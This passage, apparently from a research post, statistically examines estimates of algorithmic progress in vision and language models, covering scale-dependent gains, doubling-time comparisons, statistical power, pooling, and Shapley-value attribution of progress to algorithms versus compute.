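That is right if the equation gives transformers their own scaling exponent. The preferred equation gives all architectures the same exponents, which leaves room for some of the error Byrnes describes. Suppose a simplified version with one compute exponent settles on 0.078, halfway between the LSTM's 0.067 and the retro transformer's 0.089. It then underestimates how much larger transformers gain from their extra compute. If compute grows 4× a year, the date term absorbs the difference, and the apparent rate of progress is

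4^(0.089/0.078 − 1) ≈ 1.2× a year

with no new algorithms at all. Even if the fit settled on the LSTM's exponent, the result would be only about 1.6× a year. With these exponents, the error is real but too small to produce the whole published rate of 2.8×. The regression would also spread the initial jump from LSTMs to transformers over several years, which could account for some of the rest.

The equations that Ho and colleagues tried give mixed evidence on whether algorithmic gains grow with scale. Separate exponents for transformers improved the revised fit somewhat, but exponents that could drift over time barely changed. Either a sudden change of architecture or noisy data could produce both results.

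Another commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the experiments covered only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. One of the experimenters replied that several of the most important omissions, such as Muon and reinforcement learning, came after 2012–2023, the period the team was trying to explain. This answers the objection that the historical total is incomplete, but it also means the experiments provide little evidence about the faster rates estimated for models since 2023.

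### How compute growth can make fields look different

Suppose two fields adopt the same innovation, which reduces the compute needed, relative to the old method, by a factor proportional to C^0.2, where C is training compute. In the first field, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4× a year, so the saving grows by 4^0.2 = 1.32× a year. In the second field, compute grows only 1.5× a year, so the saving grows by 1.5^0.2 = 1.08× a year. The first field appears to progress much faster, even though both fields use the same algorithm.

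| Source of progress | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| The scale-dependent innovation alone | 1.32× (30 months) | 1.08× (103 months) |
| The same innovation plus 1.5× a year that does not depend on scale | 1.98× (12 months) | 1.63× (17 months) |

The figures in brackets are doubling times. In the first row they differ by a factor of ln 4 / ln 1.5 = 3.4, and this ratio would be the same for exponents other than 0.2. Adding progress that does not depend on scale shrinks the difference, as the second row shows. Compute growth could therefore explain more or less of an observed difference depending on what share of each field's progress is scale-dependent, and nobody has measured that share outside language models.

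Estimates of progress also depend on the amount of compute at which researchers measure it. Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy, so they measured savings at a small and shrinking amount of compute. A study that follows ever larger language models measures savings at a growing amount of compute. Even if both fields had benefited equally from scale-dependent innovations, the language study would tend to report faster progress.

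Changing the reference method can remove the apparent progress entirely. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, with zero growth, assuming that the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. Both growth rates are correct because they are measured against different baselines.

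Bootstrapping a constant-rate equation cannot reveal that gains depend on scale, because every refit applies one efficiency multiplier to runs of every size. In the two-field example, estimates of progress relative to the old method would cluster around 1.32× in the first field and 1.08× in the second. With enough models, both intervals would be narrow and would not overlap. The measured rates would differ, but an analyst would be wrong to infer from this that one field had invented better algorithms.

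Detecting the problem requires an equation that lets the gain vary with scale, such as

performance = a + b × year + c × ln(compute) + d × year × ln(compute)

If d is positive, a given increase in compute raises performance more in later years. Estimating d requires small and large models from both early and late years, but large early models are scarce because few developers could afford them. Researchers can fill that gap by using old and new methods to train models of several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did. However, even reaching the study's 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would take over 100,000 times as much compute as their largest LSTM runs.

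## Do the doubling times differ between domains?

Image classification and language modelling allow the fairest comparison of doubling times, because they are the two fields where researchers have fitted similar equations to large collections of published results. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two estimates. But both estimates are so imprecise that the comparison would probably not detect a difference even if one field were progressing several times as fast as the other.

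Neither study tests the difference formally, so the tests below are approximate calculations from the published estimates and intervals.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the question

In March 2024, Ho and colleagues compared fields by checking whether their language estimate fell within the uncertainty of earlier estimates for other fields. They concluded that progress in language models was "comparable to, and perhaps on the faster end of" progress in other domains. Their doubling time of 8.4 months does lie inside the interval for computer vision, 3.55 to 25.40 months, but that interval covers rates from 1.4× to 10× a year. The check does show that the difference is not statistically significant, since allowing for error in the language estimate could only weaken the evidence of a difference, but it reveals little about how similar the two rates are.

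Checking whether two intervals overlap can mislead in the other direction. Suppose one field has a doubling time of 6 months, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 8.9, and another has 12 months, with an interval of 8.1 to 17.8. The intervals overlap, but the ratio of the doubling times is 2, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.5, so the difference is significant. Checking for overlap doesn't account for how rarely independent errors make one estimate far too high and the other far too low.

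A better test is to calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of the two doubling times. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, so the difference is statistically significant if the interval excludes 1. In either case, the ends of the interval show how large a difference is still plausible.

### The ratio of vision to language

On a logarithmic scale, a ratio becomes a difference. A 95% interval from a normal distribution is 3.92 standard errors wide, so

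standard error = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.92

This gives standard errors of 0.50 for vision, 0.29 for the March language estimate of 8.4 months and 0.46 for the revised estimate of 6.1 months. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between vision and the revised language estimate is √(0.50² + 0.46²) = 0.68. The difference is ln(8.95 / 6.1) = 0.38, little more than half its standard error.

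| Language estimate | Vision doubling time ÷ language doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March, 8.4 months | 1.07 | 0.34 to 3.3 |
| Revised, 6.1 months | 1.5 | 0.38 to 5.6 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the first row's about 91% of the time, and one at least as large as the second row's about 57% of the time.

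The intervals also allow very unequal rates. At the upper end of the second row's interval, language models would double their efficiency about every two months if image classifiers took a year. At the lower end, image classifiers would progress about 2.6 times as fast as language models.

### How large a difference the data could miss

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. A test at the usual 5% significance level has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors.

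| | March language estimate | Revised language estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio needed for 80% power | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Chance of detecting a twofold difference | 22% | 17% |
| Chance of detecting a threefold difference | 47% | 36% |
| Data needed for 80% power to detect a twofold difference | 5.5 times as much | 7.6 times as much |

If language models progressed twice as fast as image classifiers, a study of this kind would therefore miss the difference about four times out of five. Ho and colleagues say that their test for a change in the rate of progress over time is underpowered, and the same caution applies to their comparison with vision.

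The last row uses the rule that standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of independent data. To detect a twofold difference reliably, the standard error of the difference must fall to about 0.25. That would take 550 to 760 vision models and 1,100 to 1,500 language models, up from roughly 100 and 200. Both datasets would have to grow, because the error in either language estimate alone exceeds 0.25.

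Collecting that many independent results from old papers may be impossible, so retraining old and new designs at several sizes would probably help more.

Showing that the rates are practically equal would take even more data. If ratios between 0.67 and 1.5 count as practically equal, a standard equivalence test would need about 18 to 24 times as much data to have an 80% chance of showing practical equality, even if the true rates were identical. The current results don't settle whether the rates differ or are practically equal.

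### Pooling the two estimates

An analyst who assumes that the two fields progress at the same rate can combine their estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. With the revised language estimate, language gets 54% of the weight and vision 46%. The pooled doubling time is 7.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 14.2 months.

In statistics, heterogeneity means true differences between the quantities being pooled. A common check for it is Cochran's Q, which divides each estimate's distance from the pooled value by that estimate's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. With two estimates, Q has one degree of freedom, so it would average 1 if the rates were equal and would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Q is 0.3 here, below both values.

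A standard formula for the variation between domains subtracts the degrees of freedom from Q and treats a negative result as zero, so its estimate here is zero. This is weak evidence that the domains are alike, because a 95% interval for the standard deviation between domains, calculated from the same Q, runs from zero to 8.6 on the log scale. At the upper end, a typical domain would differ from the average by a factor of more than 5,000, which is absurd. The interval is so wide because two values can easily be close by chance, even when the domains they come from vary enormously.

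Better measurements would not solve this problem. The next table is calculated as if every domain's doubling time were known exactly and these times were a random sample from a normal distribution on the log scale.

| Number of domains | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |

Whether doubling times differ between domains matters most to anyone applying the pooled rate to a field without its own estimate, such as robotics. The interval of 3.7 to 14.2 months applies to a new field only if all fields progress at the same rate. If they don't, the analyst has to assume how much the rates differ.

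| Assumed typical difference from the average field | 95% interval for the average (months) | 95% interval for a new field (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 to 14 | 3.7 to 14 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 3.1 to 18 | 2.2 to 24 |
| Factor of 2 | 2.3 to 24 | 1.2 to 44 |

A twofold difference in doubling time between fields would not be surprising, and the present data cannot rule it out. If fields can differ that much, the two studies provide almost no useful information about a third field.

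### What could be wrong with the test

The test assumes that errors in the log doubling times are roughly normal. The published intervals are nearly symmetric on that scale, which is consistent with this assumption. But Erdil and Besiroglu found that their coefficients had skewed distributions with more than one peak, and taking logarithms doesn't remove extra peaks. The revised language estimate may also have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months implies a standard error of 0.37, while its 95% interval implies 0.46. With only 100 refits, though, chance could explain the difference.

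The vision figure is also a mean, while the language figures are medians. If the vision refits follow a log-normal distribution, their median is about 7.9 months, which would make progress in vision slightly faster than the March language estimate instead of slightly slower.

| Change to the comparison with revised language data | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.38 to 5.6 |
| Approximate median for vision | 1.3 | 0.34 to 4.9 |
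| Language standard error from the 90% interval | 1.5 | 0.43 to 5.0 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the two errors | 1.5 | 0.57 to 3.8 |
| Language estimate that combines several equations | 1.2 | 0.17 to 8.2 |

None of these changes produces a significant difference. The last row allows for disagreement between equations in the language study but not in the vision study, so even that interval is probably too narrow.

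The fourth row matters because the studies are not fully independent. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both the vision and language studies, which follow the same approach. The two datasets contain different AI models, so there is little reason for their sampling errors to be correlated. Shared biases are more likely. If both fits overstated progress by the same factor, the ratio would still be right, but the pooled doubling time would be wrong by that factor and its interval would not reflect the error. Other biases would not cancel in the ratio, such as errors in reconstructed training compute, which affect the vision fit more directly because the language fit uses model size and dataset size instead.

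The vision and language data cover similar periods, 2012 to about 2022 and 2012 to 2023, but the definitions of progress differ more. The vision figure of 8.95 months covers only better use of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu separately estimate that better algorithms expand effective data by 38% a year, with a 95% interval of −47% to 134%. The language doubling time includes gains in the use of data, which account for all the progress in the revised fit. Including the data savings in vision too gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 6.7 months at 80%, closer to the revised language estimate.

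Taken at face value, the two fits suggest that vision researchers mainly learned to use compute better, while language researchers mainly learned to use data better. This difference might be real, but the evidence for it is weak. The revised language coefficients imply that effective data grew by about 127% a year, and the vision interval alone extends beyond that rate.

### Spread within language compared with the gap between domains

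| Comparison | Doubling times (months) | Longest ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and March language estimate | 8.95 and 8.4 | 1.07 |
| Vision and revised language estimate | 8.95 and 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Language before and after data corrections | 8.4 and 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Revised language fit, counting dataset size or tokens seen | 6.1 and 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Revised language fit and direct comparisons of similar models | 6.1, 11.7 and 16.6 | 2.7 |
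| Seven estimates for language models since 2023 | 2.1 to 6.7 | 3.2 |

Correcting errors in one language dataset moved the estimate almost as much as switching from language to vision. Changing the method usually moved it more.

The last two rows include more estimates, which tends to widen their ranges. The standard deviation avoids this problem. On the log scale, it is 0.44 for the seven recent language estimates and 0.27 for the pair of the vision estimate and the revised language estimate. Some of the spread within language is sampling error, and some arises because the methods measure different things, such as catching up with an existing capability or improving the best models. Comparing two fields requires using the same method for both, or differences between methods will look like differences between fields.

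### The best case for a real difference

Algorithmic progress probably varies between fields. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of computer science in which around half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Ho and colleagues describe a comparison of optimisation software from around 2001 and 2020. Better algorithms made the newer software 9 times faster at linear programming, where the constraints and the goal are linear, and 50 times faster at mixed-integer problems, where some quantities must be whole numbers. These gains imply doubling times of about six years for linear programming and 40 months for mixed-integer problems, both longer than the upper ends of the vision and language intervals.

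The optimisation figures are not exactly comparable to a training doubling time. They cover only problems that the old software could solve, so they leave out the comparison's most important finding, that newer software could handle many problems that had been intractable. But they suggest that machine learning has improved unusually quickly, and that differences between fields of computing can be large enough to detect. A difference between vision and language is harder to detect. Researchers in both fields have adopted transformers and use many of the same training methods, so their rates of progress may well be closer together than those of two unrelated fields.

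Progress in language could still be faster. Compute for language models has grown very quickly, so any innovation whose savings increase with scale would have helped more there. The strongest evidence for this view in the older data is the difference between the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet and the revised 6.1 months for language. The ratio is 2.6, and with the rough standard error of 0.20 for the ImageNet trend, its 95% interval is 0.97 to 7.1, which only just includes 1.

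However, this comparison changes the method as well as the field. Grouping the estimates by method removes most of the gap.

| Method | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for similar performance | 16 months | 11.7 and 16.6 months |
| Equation fitted to published results | 8.95 months | 6.1 months |

The language figures in the first row depend on a handful of models, and nobody retrained them as Hernandez and Brown did for vision. The match is therefore loose, but the choice of method seems to affect the estimated doubling time at least as much as the choice of field does.

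Newer language data can produce a significant difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a doubling time of 2.8 months for language models. The vision doubling time is 3.2 times as long, with an interval of 1.1 to 9.1. But the language models in that regression are mostly newer than the vision models, and their scores include gains from post-training. Errors in estimating undisclosed compute may also have inflated the estimated rate of progress. The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives 6.7 months for recent language models, which differs at most modestly from the vision estimate. Also, when the true rates are equal, comparing the most extreme pair from a long list of estimates produces a "significant" difference much more than 5% of the time.

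Fields can also be compared by how much progress they get from their research. Tadepalli tabulates estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

| Field | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

The first two rows are from Ho and Whitfill. If their ranges are 95% intervals, the ratio of language to vision is 1.5, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.2, so again there is no detectable difference. The ratio of language to chess is 2.3, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.4, which excludes 1. But these ratios compare returns to research, not rates of progress. A field with high returns can progress slowly if few people work on it, and an error in measuring research input would distort the comparison even if the doubling times were exact.

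### How other work combines the domains

The main text of *GATE* gives a single range for vision and language, a halving time of 9 to 16 months, and cites both vision studies and the language study. The ends of this range are the two central estimates for vision. The range excludes the language study's estimate of about eight months and is far narrower than the vision study's confidence interval. *GATE* also states that a unit of compute now does the work of two or more units a year earlier, which is true if the halving time is 9 months but not if it is 16.

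An appendix to *GATE* gives both fields the same rate, a doubling every nine months. The simulation itself starts with software efficiency growing at a continuous rate of 70% a year, which doubles it about every year. These central values are all compatible with the vision data. Using a common rate is a reasonable simplification when the data can't distinguish the two fields, but it is not evidence that they progress at the same rate.

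*The Closing Window* discusses limits on the compute used to train any advanced AI system, and notes that regulators would have to lower these limits as algorithms improve. The sources for its range of algorithmic progress, 3× to 60× a year, mainly concern language models, so applying the range to other kinds of AI assumes that they improve at similar rates. The range is also too wide to set a schedule for lowering the limits. After two years, a regulator would need to cut the limit 9-fold at the slow end and 3,600-fold at the fast end.

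Tadepalli's October 2026 paper contains the most explicit pooling. It combines four rates of progress, expressed as natural logarithms per year.

| Source | Rate | Doubling time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running open language models | 1.17 | 7.1 months | 1/2 |
| March language estimate | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 1/6 |
| Vision estimate | 0.92 | 9 months | 1/6 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale, from the small-scale language experiments | 0.09 | 7.7 years | 1/6 |

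Half the weight goes to running costs, which matter most in Tadepalli's model. The running-cost estimate excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. It is close to the training estimate for language, which Tadepalli takes as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. The ratio of the two rates is 1.2, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.4, so the rates could also differ by a factor of three.

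The weighted average rate is 0.92, and Tadepalli gives it a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02. The width of this range is the weighted average of the sources' own uncertainties and doesn't account for disagreement between the sources. As a result, the range excludes one of the four rates used to calculate the average.

An alternative is to pick one of the four sources at random according to its weight and then draw a rate from that source's own distribution. Repeating this many times gives a 95% range of about 0.07 to 2.5, or doubling times from about ten years down to three months. Disagreement between sources accounts for roughly 80% of the variance on the log scale. The wider distribution barely changes how often draws meet one of the paper's main conditions, that efficiency must grow faster than research input. With research input growing at Tadepalli's central rate of 0.86, about 57% of draws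 from the original distribution meet the condition, compared with about 58% from the wider one. But the wider distribution makes very slow progress far more plausible.

Nearly all of the disagreement between the estimates comes from the rate of 0.09, which leaves out the scale-dependent gains that the others include. That rate and the two highest in the table are all for language models. The vision rate, the only one from another field, is within 7% of the March language estimate.

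## Does the algorithmic share of progress differ between domains?

Published estimates differ more between fields in the algorithmic share of progress than in doubling times. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute roughly 25% to 70% of the improvement in image classification to algorithms, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models attributes 5% to 40%. Neither range is a confidence interval. Much of the gap comes from how fast compute grew between the particular models compared. Shares calculated from growth rates are around 40% in both fields, but they are too uncertain to rule out a large difference.

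### How a Shapley value divides the credit

Both studies use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. The analyst starts with the older model and switches algorithms, compute and data to the newer model's values, one at a time. The gain in predicted performance from each switch depends on which factors have already been switched. A factor's Shapley value is its average gain over all six possible orders.

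For example, the vision equation predicts that accuracy rises from 61% to 88%, or by 27.5 percentage points, between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, an image transformer from 2020. The inputs are eight years of algorithmic progress, a training set that grew from 1.28 million to about 300 million images, and a 9,100-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's list of training runs gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet and 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ViT-H/14.

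| When algorithms switch | Number of orders | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 17.7 points |
| After data only | 1 | 18.0 points |
| After compute only | 1 | 7.2 points |
| Last | 2 | 7.1 points |

In this reconstruction, the average over the six orders is 12.5 points, or 45% of the total, which is close to the 43.7% that Erdil and Besiroglu report.

Switching to newer algorithms raises accuracy much less if compute has already been switched, because accuracy then has little room to rise. Depending on the order of the switches, the algorithmic share is between 26% and 65%. Averaging over the orders is a reasonable convention for choosing one number from that range, but it relies on predictions for models that nobody trained, such as one with 2012 methods and the compute of ViT-H/14.

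### Ranges across pairs of models

The published ranges come from repeating this calculation for different pairs of well-known models. The table shows some of these pairs, including those with the highest and lowest share in each field. Ho and colleagues originally reported gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency separately, and the March column adds the two. Their NeurIPS version omits parameter efficiency because its share is almost always zero.

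| Field | Pair | Algorithmic share | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | – |
| Vision | AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | – |
| Vision | AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | – |
| Vision | ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | – |
| Language | 2012 RNN to 2016 LSTM | 40.8% (March) | 43.8% |
| Language | 2012 RNN to GPT-3 | 18.9% (March) | 24.4% |
| Language | 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 4.9% (March) | 5.0% |

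The median algorithmic share is 35% over the eleven vision pairs and about 16% over the twelve language pairs. Each set of pairs involves only six models, and every share within a set uses the same fitted coefficients. An error in those coefficients would therefore affect every share in the set, and adding more pairs would not reveal it. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues describe their shares as "for illustrative purposes only" because they come from point estimates. Neither study gives a confidence interval for any pair.

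The extreme shares mostly reflect which models were paired. The two highest vision shares come from pairs trained on the same images, so none of the progress is attributed to data, and compute grew relatively little within each pair. Without those two pairs, the vision range shrinks to 25–44%.

At the other extreme, GPT-2 used 42 times as much compute as the 2018 transformer, which came out less than five months earlier. At the revised doubling time of 6.1 months, algorithms would have improved efficiency only 1.7-fold in that time. The 5% share therefore mainly reflects OpenAI's decision to train a much larger model.

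Epoch AI summarises the vision results as about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. These figures are close to the shares for AlexNet and the newest models, but the 45% for algorithms is well above the algorithmic share for most of the pairs.

### Shares from growth rates

The algorithmic share of growth in effective compute does not depend on a pair of models. If T_compute is the doubling time of training compute and T_algorithms that of algorithmic efficiency, it is

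share = T_compute / (T_compute + T_algorithms)

Ho and colleagues make a rough version of this calculation. They estimate that since 2014, algorithms had multiplied effective compute by 22,000 and physical compute had grown about a million-fold. On a log scale, that credits algorithms with 42%, which is above nearly all of their Shapley shares. (They also say that compute doubled roughly every six months. Over nine years, that would be a 260,000-fold increase and an algorithmic share of 44%.)

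If compute doubles exactly every six months, each language estimate gives the following share. The ranges use the ends of the published 95% intervals.

| Algorithmic doubling time | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|
| March, 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 42% | 30–57% |
| Revised, 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) | 50% | 29–71% |
| Revised, several equations, 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) | 44% | 20–87% |

The last range covers almost everything from a minor role for algorithms to a dominant one, even though it does not include uncertainty about the growth of compute.

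Comparing the algorithmic share in language and vision requires a growth rate for training compute in each field. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimates that between 2009 and 2022, training compute doubled every 6.0 months for notable vision models (5.1 to 7.4) and every 4.8 months for notable language models (4.1 to 6.2). It finds no clear trend for games, so a comparable share can't be estimated for them. The vision figure covers more than ImageNet classifiers, whose training compute may have grown at a different rate.

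| Field | Compute doubling time | Algorithmic doubling time | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 6.0 months | 8.95 months | 40% | 19–63% |
| Language, March | 4.8 months | 8.4 months | 36% | 25–52% |
| Language, revised | 4.8 months | 6.1 months | 44% | 24–67% |

The language share is about four points below the vision share with the March data and about four points above it with the revised data. If the errors are independent and the compute intervals are 95% intervals, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is −31 to +24 points with the March data and −29 to +37 points with the revised data. The true shares would have to differ by 40 points or more for this comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

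Sampling error in the compute trends adds only about a percentage point to each end of the ranges, so the choice of trend matters more. Epoch AI later found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year between 2017 and 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4× to 12.2×. For the ten largest language models at any time, growth after mid-2020 was about 5× a year (3.1× to 7.3×). With the March doubling time, the algorithmic share is 31% if compute grows 9.5× a year and 38% if it grows 5×. At the slow end of the widest interval for algorithmic progress, the share would fall to 13% with 9.5× growth.

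Epoch AI's newer estimate for all fields together is that compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010. Using this figure for both vision and language would assume that compute grew at the same rate in both.

### Unequal shares from equally fast algorithms

The algorithmic share of progress also depends on how fast other inputs, such as hardware, improved, so two fields can have the same share but very different rates of algorithmic progress. In the comparison of optimisation software from 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made linear programming nine times faster and hardware made it 20 times faster. Algorithms therefore account for 42% of the combined gain on a log scale, the same share as in the first language calculation above. But algorithmic efficiency doubled about every six years in linear programming and about every eight months in language modelling.

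Two fields can also have different algorithmic shares when their algorithms improve at the same rate. Compute doubled about 13 times in the eight years between AlexNet and ViT-H/14. It doubled about 24 times over a slightly shorter period between the 2012 RNN and GPT-3, if the RNN used about as much compute as the only 2012 language model on Epoch AI's list (1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP). If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months in both fields, the growth-rate share would be 47% for the vision pair and 31% for the language pair.

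This 16-point gap comes entirely from compute. The published Shapley shares for the same pairs differ by 19 to 25 points, depending on the version of the language study. The two kinds of share are not interchangeable, but faster growth in compute could plausibly explain most of the published gap for these models.

According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute until 2020, but standalone vision models then fell behind and never caught up. The algorithmic share of progress will therefore tend to be smaller for pairs that end with a recent language model than for vision pairs from the same years.

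The form of the equations may explain some of the remaining difference. In the vision equation, better algorithms mostly act on the same term as compute, so doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. The revised language equation has separate terms for model size and data, and nearly all algorithmic progress is in the data term. Doubling the number of parameters shrinks the size term by about 6%, while doubling effective data shrinks the data term by 2%. The two terms are similar in size for small models, so an algorithmic doubling lowers the loss less than a doubling of model size does. The two doublings count equally in a growth-rate share, but the algorithmic one counts for less in a Shapley share. The data separate parameter efficiency from data efficiency poorly, so this part of the contrast depends on a weakly supported result, that nearly all algorithmic progress is in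 the data term.

### How much the share varies within language

Mertens and colleagues use a regression on 809 language models to divide the change in score between two models, measured in log-odds, into four parts. The result depends a lot on which two models are compared, even when the field, benchmark and coefficients stay the same.

| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
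|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The models in the left column had the highest scores in the first and last periods of the data. Compute accounts for more than all of the improvement between them. The models in the right column are the first and the smallest to reach a modest score. Compute fell 50-fold between them, so better methods account for all of the improvement and make up for the lost compute. Shared algorithmic progress contributed the same amount in both cases.

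The left column also depends on an outside guess at GPT-4.5's compute. With Epoch AI's much lower estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the same coefficients, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 1.9, or from 116% of the improvement to about 76%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's score to compute, but these are shares of each model's level of performance, not of the improvement between them. They also use Shapley values to explain why scores vary across models, and find that shared progress explains only 3% to 10% of the variation, depending on the sample. That range doesn't estimate the algorithmic share of progress over time, because the models all came out within two and a half years and the analysis counts developers' own methods separately.

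The measure of performance can matter too. For image classification, switching from accuracy to log-odds barely changes the shares, with the share for AlexNet to ViT-H/14 going from 43.7% to 43.0%. Changing the task can have more effect. When Mertens and colleagues replace their broad knowledge test with difficult mathematics problems, the efficiency gain from shared progress rises from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and compute's share of the best model's score falls slightly over time instead of rising.

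*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measures performance by how much time people save on consulting, data analysis and management tasks when they use language models. It attributes 56% of the reduction in time to compute and 44% to algorithms. The algorithmic share is almost the same as the one for AlexNet and ViT-H/14, but it is a residual that also includes users getting better at working with the models.

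All these calculations assume that the contributions of algorithms and compute can be separated. An essay published by the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that much model research was valuable mainly because it prevented the failures that come with scale, which made larger training runs possible. If so, dividing the credit is somewhat arbitrary, because neither the research nor the extra compute would have achieved much alone.

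The algorithmic share also depends on how scale-dependent gains are counted. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gain, on a log scale, to changes whose benefit grows with compute. If compute doubles every six months, the algorithmic share is 35% when the gains from those changes are counted as algorithmic and 4% when they are counted as due to compute.

### Whether the contrast survives

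The Shapley shares are lower for the chosen language models than for the chosen vision models. This difference describes those models fairly, but it is not good evidence that algorithms matter less in language modelling. Calculating shares from growth rates removes the contrast, and which domain has the larger share then depends on the version of the language data the analyst uses.

The shares could still differ. If compute grew at the same rate in both fields, growth-rate shares would differ only if the algorithmic doubling times did, and the data constrain that difference poorly. For example, if the vision share were exactly 40%, the interval for the ratio of the vision and revised language doubling times would allow a language share anywhere from about 20% to 79% with the same growth in compute.

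A better comparison would calculate Shapley shares for the same hypothetical step in each field and estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the shares. An analyst could fit equations of the same form to both datasets and apply them to a step such as 2012 to 2021, with a 1,000-fold increase in compute and the same proportional growth in data. The analyst would then resample the papers several thousand times, each time refitting both equations, recalculating the two shares and recording the difference. The middle 95% of those differences would be the missing confidence interval.

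Epoch AI has done something similar for the growth of training compute. It divided that growth between faster hardware, more hardware and longer training, and recalculated the shares in each of 500 bootstrap samples. The materials for comparing vision and language are also public. Erdil and Besiroglu link to their code and dataset, and Epoch AI hosts the code for the language study.

Matching the cases would remove the effect of choosing particular pairs of models, but because it would add no data, the interval for the difference would probably still be wide and include zero.
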